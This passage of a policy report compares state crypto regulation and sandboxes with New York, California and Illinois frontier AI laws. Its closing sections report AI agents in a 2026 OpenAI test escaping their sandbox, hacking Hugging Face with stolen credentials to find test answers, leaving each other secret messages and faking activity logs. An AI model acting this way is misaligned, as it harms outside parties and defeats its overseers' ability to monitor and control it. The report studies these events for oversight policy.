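| Moves its headquarters to Texas and keeps selling everywhere | All duties remain | All duties remain | All duties remain |
| Trains its models outside the state and sells them there | All duties remain | All duties remain | All duties remain |
| Refuses the state's customers but keeps staff there who develop the models | All duties remain | All duties remain | All duties remain |
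| Has no customers, development or operations in the state | Duties still apply as written | No duties | Framework, audit and reporting duties still apply as written; no filing or fee |

A threat to relocate could still work politically. A governor who fears losing several thousand well-paid jobs may weaken a bill even if the lab would still have to obey it after moving to Texas. But lawmakers should distinguish this from Kraken's situation in New York, because Kraken could end its duties there by closing accounts. A lab that moved its headquarters but kept selling nationwide would pay for the move and still have the same duties.

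A lenient state can't exempt an AI lab from another state's rules. Even if Texas promised never to regulate frontier models, a lab there would still have to follow New York's rules on models sold to New Yorkers. Similarly, a Wyoming charter could not exempt a crypto company from other states' rules.

### Withdrawing a model from one state

A lab could instead copy Kraken and refuse a state's customers. But Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to offer their models nationwide, including in California, New York and Illinois, and the likely costs support that view.

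In the earlier example, a lab spends $5 million to comply with the first state's law and can reuse 90% of the work, so New York adds $500,000 a year. Suppose the lab earns $500 million, half of it from US customers, and New Yorkers supply 6% of that half. Leaving New York would save the lab $500,000 but lose it $15 million in revenue. The cost of complying is about 3% of the lab's revenue from the state, whereas for a small exchange in 2015, the cost of entering New York could exceed everything it expected to earn there.

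AI developers might find it worthwhile to withdraw from a state that demanded more than disclosure, such as a license that an agency could refuse or a test that delayed every release by months. A state with few customers would be easier to abandon than New York, so a small state that passed an unusually strict law would be more likely to lose access to the newest models.

Withdrawing fully from a state would also be harder than blocking its residents from a website. Suppose a lab refuses New York customers but sells access to a Texas software company, which builds the model into an accounting program used in Albany. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, so the software company has no duties under the act. The lab might still have duties, because its model could count as "operating" in New York, and the act does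 not define that word. To avoid that risk, the lab would have to forbid its business customers to serve New Yorkers, and would then lose some of those customers' business in other states.

A lab might find it easier to keep its best model out of New York and offer a smaller one there. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a method called distillation. New York's original act covered such models, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left them out of its definition of frontier models. If training the small model took fewer than 10^26 operations, the lab could sell it in New York without bringing the large model under the act. The lab could not be certain of that total, because the act does not specify whether to count computing power used to generate artificial training data.

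New Yorkers would then get a weaker product, and the state would receive no reports about the stronger one. If someone in another state used the stronger model to attack a bank's computers, the damage could still reach New York. Withholding a model from New Yorkers therefore does not remove its dangers to them, whereas an exchange that closes its New York accounts stops putting those customers' deposits at risk.

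### Training and internal use elsewhere

The most useful way to avoid New York's act may be to keep an unreleased model out of the state. Suppose a lab trains a model in Nevada and lets only its San Francisco staff use it, and the model deceives the lab seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident. California's law requires a report, and so will Illinois's act once it is in force. New York's scope clause appears to exclude the model if nobody developed or operated it there.

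Lawyers could read the clause differently. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes the act as applying to developers that develop, deploy or operate "one or more" frontier models in New York. On that reading, a lab that sold an older frontier model in the state might also have to report on the secret one in San Francisco. But the statute's wording limits the act to the models themselves, which favors the lab. DFS's new office could address the question in its rules, though a court might reject an interpretation that stretched the text.

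To use this gap, a lab would need to keep its New York staff away from its most capable model. If an engineer there helped to train the model, or if staff there used it to write code, it would be partly developed or operating in the state. This separation could be a nuisance for a company whose employees share tools across offices.

MultiState suggests that the clause could help protect New York's act from a constitutional challenge. But the clause also gives New York less information about models that a lab uses only outside New York. The state therefore depends partly on California and Illinois to require reports about those models and share what they learn.

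Moving the work abroad makes little difference to a lab that still sells in the US. The three laws count computing power wherever the computers are. A lab that trained a model in Norway and sold it in New York would have to produce the same framework and reports as one that trained it in Albany. If the lab used the model only in London, New York's act would not apply, but California's and Illinois's laws have no exception for internal use abroad.

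A state can enforce its law against a US lab because the courts can reach the lab's offices, bank accounts and customers. Enforcement would be harder against a foreign developer with no American business that published a model's weights for anyone to download. A download by a New Yorker would probably count as deployment in the state, because the definition includes making a model available for copying. But the Attorney General would struggle to collect a $1 million penalty from a company with no assets in the country, or to take back a file that thousands of people had already copied.

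## Did regulatory sandboxes teach regulators anything?

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product without following some of the usual rules, for a limited time and under a regulator's supervision. The company avoids the cost of a full license until it knows whether the product works. The regulator, in theory, learns which rules protect customers and which only keep new companies out. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox to applicants in 2016, and Arizona created the first American one in 2018. If states learn by experimenting with regulation, sandboxes should be where they do so most deliberately.

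### From application to exit in Arizona

Suppose the Texas exchange develops a new way for workers to send wages abroad as tokens. It would normally need a money transmitter license before offering the service in Arizona. To enter the state's sandbox instead, it pays the Attorney General's Office $500, describes its product and testing plan, and explains how it would compensate customers if something went wrong and how it would close the test down. The office answers within 90 days. *First in the Nation* (Watkins, Daniels and Slayton, 2018) notes that an ordinary license application requires much more detail, including audited accounts. Watkins and Daniels helped write the sandbox law, so the paper gives its supporters' view.

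The Arizona Legislature's *41-5605. Scope* exempts a company admitted to the sandbox from most state requirements that come with a license, although the Attorney General can reimpose particular ones. The company also counts as licensed under any federal law that requires a state license. Without that clause, a cryptocurrency exchange could be exempt from Arizona's license and still commit a federal crime by operating without one. Consumer fraud laws and the state's interest rate caps still apply.

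In return, the company accepts limits on its business. The limits are higher for companies that show they have enough capital and manage their risks well.

| Limit for a money transmitter | Standard | Higher |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 17,500 |
| Each transaction | $2,500 | $15,000 |
| Total per customer | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The test lasts up to 24 months. At least 30 days before it ends, the company must either say that it will close the service within 60 days of the end date or request an extension of up to a year while it seeks a license, according to Justia's *41-5607. Exit requirements* (2025). The Attorney General can also remove a company early, and the company cannot appeal, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. According to the same summary, the Attorney General must include the program's results in an annual report that recommends changes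 to the law, so one company's test is supposed to help improve the rules for others.

### Few companies applied

Eric Peterson's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022) counted 18 American sandboxes in finance, insurance, legal services and other fields. Only five had ever had a participant: the financial programs in Arizona, Hawaii and West Virginia, a federal one at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and a legal services program run by Utah's Supreme Court. Together they had attracted 67 companies, 29 of them in the Utah program.

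More states have since created sandboxes, but participation remains low. Rees Empey (2025), who promotes sandboxes for the Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank, told Kansas senators in March 2025 that 15 states were running them, with around 40 participants in all. He left out programs that had closed, such as Hawaii's, and probably the Utah court's program, so his total doesn't show a decline from Peterson's 67. Still, the average state had fewer than three participants. *Regulatory Sandboxes*, by the law professor Hilary Allen, reports that Arizona had one current participant and 13 former ones in April 2025, or about two companies a year since its sandbox opened.

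Part of the problem is the size of the market. The hypothetical exchange used earlier, which earns $20 a year from each customer, would bring in $200,000 a year from 10,000 customers, and that might not pay for the staff to run the test. Andrew Lorentz, a lawyer quoted in American Banker's *States entice fintechs by giving them freedom to experiment*, said that companies seeking venture funding "can't confine" themselves to a single state. Wyoming set no initial limit on customers, but its Division of Banking normally requires a real physical presence in the state. RealClearPolicy's *States Can Attract More Entrepreneurs by Sharing Sandboxes* reports that Wyoming had struggled to recruit a single applicant, despite its reputation as a crypto haven.

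Some of the tests were also too small to teach a regulator much. Grain, a California company whose app attached a line of credit to a customer's bank account, recruited up to 30 testers in Arizona through friends of friends. BrightFi tested a banking app on a small group that included some of its own employees, according to Route Fifty's *Relaxed Rules Attract Entrepreneurs to State 'Sandboxes'* (2021). These trials could show whether an app worked, but not what would happen when thousands of strangers used it and some missed payments or fell for scams. Grain did benefit, signing a bank as a partner in 2019 and becoming available nationwide the next year.

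### Hawaii's crypto lab

Hawaii ran the sandbox most relevant to crypto. In 2017 its financial regulator decided that crypto companies needed a money transmitter license and had to hold cash equal to the value of the tokens they kept for customers. A company holding $1 million of customers' bitcoin therefore needed another $1 million in cash, and more whenever the price rose. According to Peterson, this rule kept nearly all crypto companies out.

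Hawaii's Digital Currency Innovation Lab opened in March 2020. The state's regulator promised not to act against participants as long as they operated as their applications described. Eleven companies started that August, and four more joined in June 2021, among them the exchange Gemini. The lab was easy to enter, and officials advertised it well. They also admitted BlockFi, a crypto lender that New Jersey ordered in July 2021 to stop offering interest-bearing accounts, so admission did not prove that a company was safe.

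In January 2024 Hawaii's regulator announced that digital currency companies would no longer need its money transmitter license, though a company that also moves customers' dollars may still need one. This is the clearest case of a state crypto sandbox leading to a rule change for a whole industry. But officials had known since at least 2020 that the cash rule was unworkable, which was why they created the lab. The trial therefore didn't reveal the problem, though it may have reassured them that they could drop the license.

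### Why tests rarely crossed borders

Reciprocity could make a small state's sandbox more attractive. If Arizona and Wyoming accepted each other's participants, the Texas exchange could test its wage service in both after one full application. RealClearPolicy counted 11 states with sandboxes by about 2022, seven of which had laws allowing such arrangements. No state had announced an agreement with another state, but JD Supra reported that Arizona had signed one with Taiwan's financial regulator in 2018.

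A reciprocity clause may do little by itself. Under Wyoming's terms, a company already in another state's sandbox might be exempt from the physical-presence rule, but it must still apply to Wyoming. States had more success sharing the work of ordinary licensing. By 2020, 27 of them had joined an agreement to rely on one another's reviews of money transmitter applications, so an inability to cooperate does not explain the lack of sandbox agreements.

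An international trial had similar problems. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited companies in October 2020 to test products in several countries at once. Each applicant had to meet the entry rules of every country it chose. Allen reports that 38 companies applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. When she wrote in 2025, there had been no second round.

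This is partly because applicants must pass every regulator's entry test. If three regulators each accept half of all applicants and decide independently, only one applicant in eight will pass all three tests. A cross-border sandbox that keeps every test has the same defect as a patchwork of licenses.

### What British companies gained

The best evidence that sandboxes work comes from Britain, which has had far more participants than any state. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses companies' entry in successive groups to compare their funding before and after, with similar companies outside the sandbox as controls. After entering, companies raised 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

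An earlier version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), suggests why. Small and young companies gained most, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a company. Companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less help from the regulator's staff. The study of New York's BitLicense described earlier found a similar pattern among investors, though the BitLicense is a strict license rather than a relaxation of the rules.

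Peterson cites British figures of more than 700 participants and a survival rate of about 80%. The participant count is probably too high for the sandbox alone. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counts 111 companies that entered between 2016 and 2019, so the 700 may include companies that only received advice. If so, the survival rate would describe a different group from the companies in the sandbox.

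Hellmann and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the sandbox itself made companies grow. Participants did better than matched companies outside it, but they did no better after entering the sandbox than before. The regulator may have picked stronger companies. The samples were small, with 46 matched pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

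They did find a benefit for other companies. After one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money. They suggest this happened because newcomers could copy solutions the regulator had already accepted. For example, the regulator let one crowdfunding platform's investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. That is some evidence of public learning, though the regulator may have favored industries that were about to grow anyway.

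### Did the regulators need to waive anything?

Allen's main objection is that funding, survival and patents are benefits to companies and don't show that regulators wrote better rules or that customers were better off. Cornelli and colleagues partly agree, cautioning that their results do not prove that sandboxes improve overall welfare.

She also doubts that regulators see a useful sample of companies. A company that already complies with the law has no reason to enter a sandbox, and one that thinks the law does not apply to it will also stay away. Officials who have chosen a company may want it to succeed, and if they lack technical knowledge, they may adopt its view of the risks. They may also be reluctant to share what they learn with regulators who are sponsoring its rivals.

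Canada's experience with crypto supports Allen's concern. She draws on research by Douglas Sarro, who found that trading platforms still could not comply with securities law when their sandbox terms ended. Regulators could have shut the platforms down but let them continue under special rules. Regulators generally acted on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities or had already seriously harmed customers.

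Supporters reply that counting participants misses much of what sandboxes do. Empey says that some companies approach a sandbox and learn that they can already operate legally, which saves them the cost of a lawyer or lobbyist. This is a real benefit, but it also supports Allen's case, because regulators can give such advice without granting a waiver. Allen cites a 2019 report prepared for the United Nations, which found that regulators could settle most questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. Nearly two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated what a sandbox would cost to run.

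Advice is not enough, however, when a rule forbids the activity the regulator wants to study. Utah did not let non-lawyers own law firms, so nobody could measure how such firms treated clients there until the court relaxed the rule. By November 2021, its sandbox participants had provided more than 8,400 legal services and drawn four complaints, and the court's innovation office published the figures regularly. Clients may not recognize bad legal advice, so few complaints do not prove good service. Still, Utah collected evidence it could not have got by meeting with the companies, which most financial sandboxes failed to do.

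### Sandboxes for AI

Utah applied the sandbox idea to AI in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* describes how companies can apply for "regulatory mitigation" while a state Learning Lab supervises their AI tests. An agreement can, for example, reduce fines or give a company time to fix a violation before it faces a penalty.

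The office's first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Months later, in March 2025, Utah's legislature passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data. This looks like regulatory learning, since the office had been studying the subject, but the office probably learned more from talking to clinicians and companies than from the trial, which had had little time to produce results.

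A later agreement, announced in January 2026, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, which the usual rules would not allow. Doctors first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they found no mistakes in 250, the true error rate could still be a little over 1%, by a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). A larger trial could narrow that range, but Utah can learn something useful even from this limited test.

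Texas created a broader program in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. Companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licenses or approvals normally required, and must report quarterly to the state's Department of Information Resources. No company could yet be a third of the way through a full 36-month test. Ryan Nabil wrote in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (October 2025) that it remained to be seen whether state AI sandboxes would attract participants or lead to better rules.

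Nabil supports sandboxes but criticizes the SANDBOX Act, the federal bill named in his title. As introduced in 2025, the bill would let the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy waive almost any federal regulation for an AI company for up to 12 years, whereas most financial sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years. The office is not a regulator and lacks the expertise of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, yet its director could overrule those agencies on appeal. Nabil also objects that a company would keep its exemption while competitors still had to obey the rule, and that the bill has no good way to turn test results into changes that apply to everyone.

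He would prefer separate sandboxes run by the agencies that know each field. The FDA has since announced something similar. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* describes a pilot that lets up to 40 manufacturers, ten for each clinical use, offer digital health devices that the agency has not yet authorized.

### What could a state waive for a frontier developer?

These programs make sense in medicine because a company normally needs permission to prescribe drugs or sell a medical device. The three state frontier laws require no such permission, and the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois require so little that waiving them would barely help a lab.

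A state could offer to waive the other duties, such as incident reports or summaries of risk assessments, but it learns about the models through those duties. Arizona's sandbox removes a license requirement and adds monitoring. A frontier sandbox built on current law would mostly remove monitoring, so officials could end up knowing less than they would under the ordinary rules.

Once its audit requirement begins in 2028, Illinois could make a better bargain if legislators allowed it. The state could excuse a lab from one annual audit in exchange for letting state specialists watch its safety tests. Officials would see more than the redacted audit report they would otherwise receive. A sandbox would also have a clearer purpose if a state required approval before each major release, as New York does for a BitLicense holder's new products.

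### Testing a frontier model on a small group

Arizona's limits work because the losses fall mainly on the customers who sign up. If a money transmitter in the sandbox failed under the standard limits, it could harm at most 10,000 customers, none of whom could have sent more than $25,000 in total. A cap on users does not contain the dangers that frontier AI laws address. One user who got help making a biological weapon could harm people outside the sandbox, and so could a model that evaded its developer's control.

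A small test can also miss rare dangers. Suppose one user in a million would try to use a model for a catastrophic attack. A test with 10,000 users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million users would include about 100. The regulator could run the test for two years without an incident and learn almost nothing about that risk. But if the model gave bad medical advice to one user in 100, about 100 people in the test would receive it, and the regulator could learn much more about that problem.

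Labs can look for rare dangers more directly by paying specialists to try to make a model fail. A few biologists who ask a model for help with a dangerous virus may learn more in a week than a regulator would from 10,000 ordinary users. A lab can run such a test without a waiver of the frontier laws, but the state needs people who can judge whether the lab ran it well. Otherwise officials would rely on the lab's own account, which is the weakness Allen sees in financial sandboxes. New York's new AI office would have to recruit these people before it could judge the tests.

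## Did state supervision catch harm that federal agencies missed?

A company in a sandbox largely chooses what its regulator sees, whereas a supervisor with ordinary powers can demand its financial records. For years, only states used this power to protect crypto exchange customers, because the federal registration that exchanges needed dealt with money laundering. If state-by-state regulation has a benefit to weigh against its drawbacks, there should be cases where a state stopped a fraud or shortfall before a federal agency did.

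### Bitfinex and Tether

Tether issues the most widely used stablecoin, and the people who control it also control the exchange Bitfinex. In April 2019 New York's Attorney General alleged that Bitfinex had tried to cover an $850 million loss by taking at least $700 million from Tether's reserves. SiliconANGLE's *iFinex agrees to pay $18.5M to settle New York Tether lawsuit* (2021) traces the loss to Crypto Capital, a payment processor in Panama.

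DFS had no license to revoke, since Bitfinex had left New York in 2015 instead of applying for one. The Attorney General subpoenaed the companies under the Martin Act, the state's broad securities fraud law. They fought the subpoena in what the law firm Hunton calls "protracted litigation." Orrick's *New York reaches $18.5 million settlement with virtual currency operators* (2021) reports that they settled in February 2021 for $18.5 million. The settlement was about 2% of the hidden loss, and the companies admitted no wrongdoing.

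The settlement's other terms mattered more than the money. According to Bloomberg's *Crypto Exchange Bitfinex Settles With New York to End Probe* (2021), Tether had to send New York quarterly reports on its reserves for two years. The crypto critic David Gerard points out that Tether also had to publish what the reserves consisted of, so a holder in Ohio could check them too.

Federal officials were also looking into Tether. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, subpoenaed both companies in December 2017 but did not fine Tether until October 2021, when it imposed a $41 million penalty. New York disclosed the missing money 30 months before that fine and won a court order against further loans from the reserves, though it acted too late to stop the $700 million transfer.

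### BlockFi and Celsius

BlockFi, a company in Jersey City, took in customers' crypto, lent it out and paid them interest. On July 19, 2021, New Jersey's Bureau of Securities ordered it to stop selling these accounts. By then BlockFi held the equivalent of $14.7 billion from the accounts, which it had not registered with any federal or state securities regulator, according to Orrick's *New Jersey orders company to stop selling unregistered securities* (2021).

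The bureau could find this violation without an examiner because BlockFi advertised the accounts openly. Officials only had to decide that the accounts were securities and check that nobody had registered them. The bureau used a summary order, which it can issue without holding a hearing first.

Tran and Lindenbaum (2021), in *In Jersey, Anything’s Legal As Long as You Don’t Get Caught*, note that the order covered only new customers in New Jersey, and the bureau postponed its effective date several times while it negotiated. But a consent order from the New Jersey Bureau of Securities (2022) describes a working group of state securities regulators that investigated the accounts together.

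In February 2022, BlockFi agreed to pay $50 million to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and up to $50 million to the states in equal shares. The New Jersey Attorney General (2022) put the state's share at $943,396.22, which is $50 million divided by 53. New Jersey acted first but received no more than a state or territory that had done nothing until the settlement. Equal shares give states little incentive to investigate, though they benefited residents of the other 52 jurisdictions.

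Under the settlement, BlockFi also stopped opening interest accounts for new US customers. Nine months later, in November, it froze withdrawals and went bankrupt. The settlement therefore protected people who would otherwise have signed up in between, but existing customers had kept their accounts and lost access to their money.

Celsius ran a similar business with a worse outcome. New Jersey ordered it to stop selling its accounts in September 2021, and securities officials in Texas, Alabama and Kentucky also began proceedings that month. Celsius still accepted new money from ordinary American investors until April 2022. It froze withdrawals in June and filed for bankruptcy in July, owing customers about $4.7 billion. The SEC sued in July 2023, 22 months after New Jersey's order.

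The states had issued orders against two dangerous companies over missing registrations, without finding either company insolvent. Registration would have forced both to publish audited accounts, which might have exposed their financial condition, but neither registered before it failed.

### The Paxos order

DFS had a different kind of power over Paxos, a New York trust company that issued BUSD, a stablecoin branded for Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. In February 2023, DFS ordered Paxos to stop issuing new BUSD. JURIST's *New York financial regulator orders crypto firm Paxos to halt issuance* (2023) quotes the department's reason, which was "several unresolved issues" in how Paxos oversaw its relationship with Binance. Customers could still redeem their tokens for at least another year.

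People around the world held about $16 billion of BUSD, yet one state supervisor could end the product without a lawsuit, a vote or another state's consent. The SEC warned Paxos the same month that it might sue over the token, but later dropped the matter.

DFS acted late on the underlying problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *NYDFS Settles with Stablecoin Issuer for Alleged Compliance Failures*, a due diligence firm had found $1.6 billion in transactions by illicit actors on Binance's platform. Paxos's compliance managers still told colleagues that Binance's controls were reasonable, and DFS alleged that they failed to pass the warnings to the board. The department settled with Paxos in 2025 for $48.5 million, including $22 million that Paxos had to spend on improving compliance. The order limited future misuse of the token, but the penalty came years after the suspicious transactions.

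### Companies that failed under state supervision

Prime Trust held cash and tokens for other crypto companies under a Nevada trust charter. Bitcoin Magazine's *Nevada FID Files Court Petition To Place Prime Trust In Receivership* reports, citing the state's court petition, that the company lost access to some old digital wallets in 2021. Nevada alleged that those wallets contained tens of millions of dollars in assets and that the company then used customers' money to buy replacement crypto (Kharif, 2023).

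Nevada's Financial Institutions Division ordered Prime Trust to stop taking deposits on June 21, 2023. *Nevada Financial Institutions Division Statement Regarding Prime Trust LLC* (Williams, 2023) says the division had been "actively monitoring" the company's solvency ahead of a possible merger. Yet Blockworks' *Nevada regulator says Prime Trust can’t meet withdrawal requests* reports that Prime Trust's debts exceeded its assets by $12 million as of March. Another company had just abandoned a plan to buy Prime Trust, and by the day of the order customers could no longer withdraw.

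Five days later, Nevada asked a court to appoint a receiver for Prime Trust. In its petition, the state said the company owed customers $85.7 million in cash but was short only $861,000 in crypto, according to Blockworks' *Nevada regulator claims Prime Trust owes customers $85.7M in fiat alone*. An examiner who compared bank balances with customers' cash accounts in 2022 might well have found the cash shortfall.

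Licensing in other states did not help catch the harm. According to the Alaska Department of Commerce's *Cease and Desist and Revocation Order*, Alaska licensed Prime Trust in March 2022, after the company had lost the wallets, and learned of Nevada's order on June 22, 2023, the day after the freeze. Alaska could revoke the license, but it had no information that would have made it act earlier.

New York's stricter regime had its own failure. In February 2021, Gemini, an exchange with a trust charter from the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), launched a program called Earn that let customers earn interest by lending their crypto to another company, Genesis Global Capital. Genesis halted repayments in November 2022. DFS could examine Gemini, but Genesis Global Capital, which held the assets, had no DFS license of its own.

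The SEC sued Gemini and Genesis in January 2023. New York's Attorney General followed in October, alleging that Gemini knew Genesis's loans were risky and did not tell customers. According to her suit, the more than 230,000 investors included at least 29,000 New Yorkers. DFS settled with Gemini in February 2024. Gemini agreed to pay a $37 million fine for failures that included poor checks on Genesis, and to return at least $1.1 billion to customers. Most customers received their crypto that May, after 18 months without access to it. New York's action helped repair the harm, but the state had examined Gemini without preventing it, and a federal agency sued first.

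### Did New York keep FTX out?

FTX was two exchanges under one brand. The main one, based in the Bahamas, officially barred Americans. The smaller FTX US registered with the federal Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and held money transmitter licenses in multiple states. It had no BitLicense from New York and did not accept the state's residents.

When both exchanges collapsed in November 2022, that restriction protected New Yorkers who would otherwise have had FTX US accounts. Customers in other states waited more than two years for payouts from the bankruptcy. The states that had licensed FTX US had not publicly challenged how it held customers' assets. Most of the missing money belonged to customers of the Bahamian exchange, whose accounts state examiners did not supervise.

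Texas came closest to catching the harm at FTX. In October 2022, an official of its securities board stated under oath in another company's bankruptcy case that the board was investigating whether FTX's interest-paying accounts were unregistered securities. As with BlockFi, a state was investigating the right company, but not for the conduct that caused the harm.

New York's protection was also incomplete. In the suit over Earn, the Attorney General alleged that Genesis's loans had at one point been heavily concentrated in Alameda Research, the trading firm of FTX's founder. So a New Yorker who could not open an FTX account could still lend to a company that lent to FTX's sister firm. Federal supervision did better in one part of the FTX group. Federal rules required LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX had bought, to keep customers' assets separate, and it stayed solvent.

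### When did a second regulator help?

| Company | First public state action | First public federal action on the same conduct | Customers lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex and Tether | April 2019 | October 2021 | No general freeze |
| BlockFi | July 2021 | February 2022 | November 2022 |
| Celsius | September 2021 | July 2023 | June 2022 |
| Paxos (BUSD) | February 2023 | February 2023 (a warning) | No |
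| Gemini Earn | October 2023 | January 2023 | November 2022 |
| FTX US | October 2022 (an inquiry) | December 2022 | November 2022 |
| Prime Trust | June 2023 | None before the freeze | June 2023 |

States were furthest ahead of federal agencies in cases against companies that the states did not license. A securities bureau or attorney general saw a business operating without the registration it seemed to need, and could demand records or order it to stop without anyone else's approval. When many officials have these powers, it is more likely that one of them will act. Defenders of state regulation can fairly cite BlockFi and Tether, though both cases are better evidence for broad investigative powers than for 50 licensing systems.

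Routine supervision has a weaker record. It worked at Paxos because DFS could examine the company and stop the product. Nevada had similar authority over Prime Trust but acted only after the money was gone, and the other licensing states could not compensate because they did not know about the loss. Additional state licenses do little good if every regulator relies on the same home state to check the company's bank statements.

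Several of these losses also began in companies that the state did not supervise: Crypto Capital in Panama, Genesis, and FTX in the Bahamas. Examination powers help only if they cover the company where the risk is. The staff a state needs depends on the violation. A few lawyers can spot an unregistered product from an advertisement, but finding a shortfall in a custodian's accounts takes people who can trace tokens through wallets.

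### A test of California's reporting law

The first serious test of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, came in July 2026, seven months after the law took effect. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke out of OpenAI's research systems and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from hacking.

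The models were in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in with stolen credentials. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

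Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for OpenAI to have to report it to the state, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no catastrophe on the scale the law describes, so the attack did not fit three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

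The remaining kind, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out, because the law excludes only deception that a developer deliberately provoked in a test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of its staff. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, though the state would have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED reads the law as excluding the evaluation altogether, and the office evidently saw no duty to report either.

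Lawmakers had narrowed this part of the law. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that limited some incident categories to events that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions as SB 53, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference even if their laws had been in force.

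OpenAI said it had told law enforcement and other authorities, but it did so by choice. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but it had no equivalent rule for a company whose software did the hacking.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered outside organizations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups suing five AI companies also allege unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to Philadelphia's police.

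Even a better definition would not have given the state an early warning, because the law's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. Prime Trust knew that it had lost its wallets, but OpenAI says it did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later.

### Could a state examiner have seen it?

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, used OpenAI's records to reconstruct much of what the agents did. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. A dangerous model can therefore leave evidence that outsiders with the right skills can interpret, much as an insolvent exchange does.

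But OpenAI decided what these investigators could examine. It limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. This ruled out asking whether management ignored warnings, which a supervisor would want to know. A DFS examiner at a crypto company does not have to accept such terms.

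California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has no such examiners for AI under SB 53. Developers send the office their incident reports and risk summaries through the state's cybersecurity center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute's text, published by the California Legislature, exempts these documents from public records requests.

The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget gives the office $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to a California Senate budget paper. But more than two-thirds of the money is federal, and the office handles disaster recovery, emergency communications, earthquake safety and homeland security. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people there could read a model's activity logs. At least one specialist has joined the office, after co-writing *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying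 out SB 53.

Spangler reported that New York's fee-funded AI office had no full-time staff until September 2026, so it is starting with fewer people. It can draw on DFS's long experience of examining companies, but unless lawmakers add a right to inspect, that experience will help mainly in judging the documents developers file.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers are obeying SB 53. Assembly committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised. This accusation is not a state finding. The public also cannot count incident reports because they are confidential, though the law requires the emergency office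 to publish anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says the state needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A duty to report any unauthorized entry into an outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt, would have covered the Hugging Face attack once OpenAI knew about it.

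### What the subpoena found

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, got further with older powers. His office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI then acknowledged losing control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, of which it had publicly disclosed 27.

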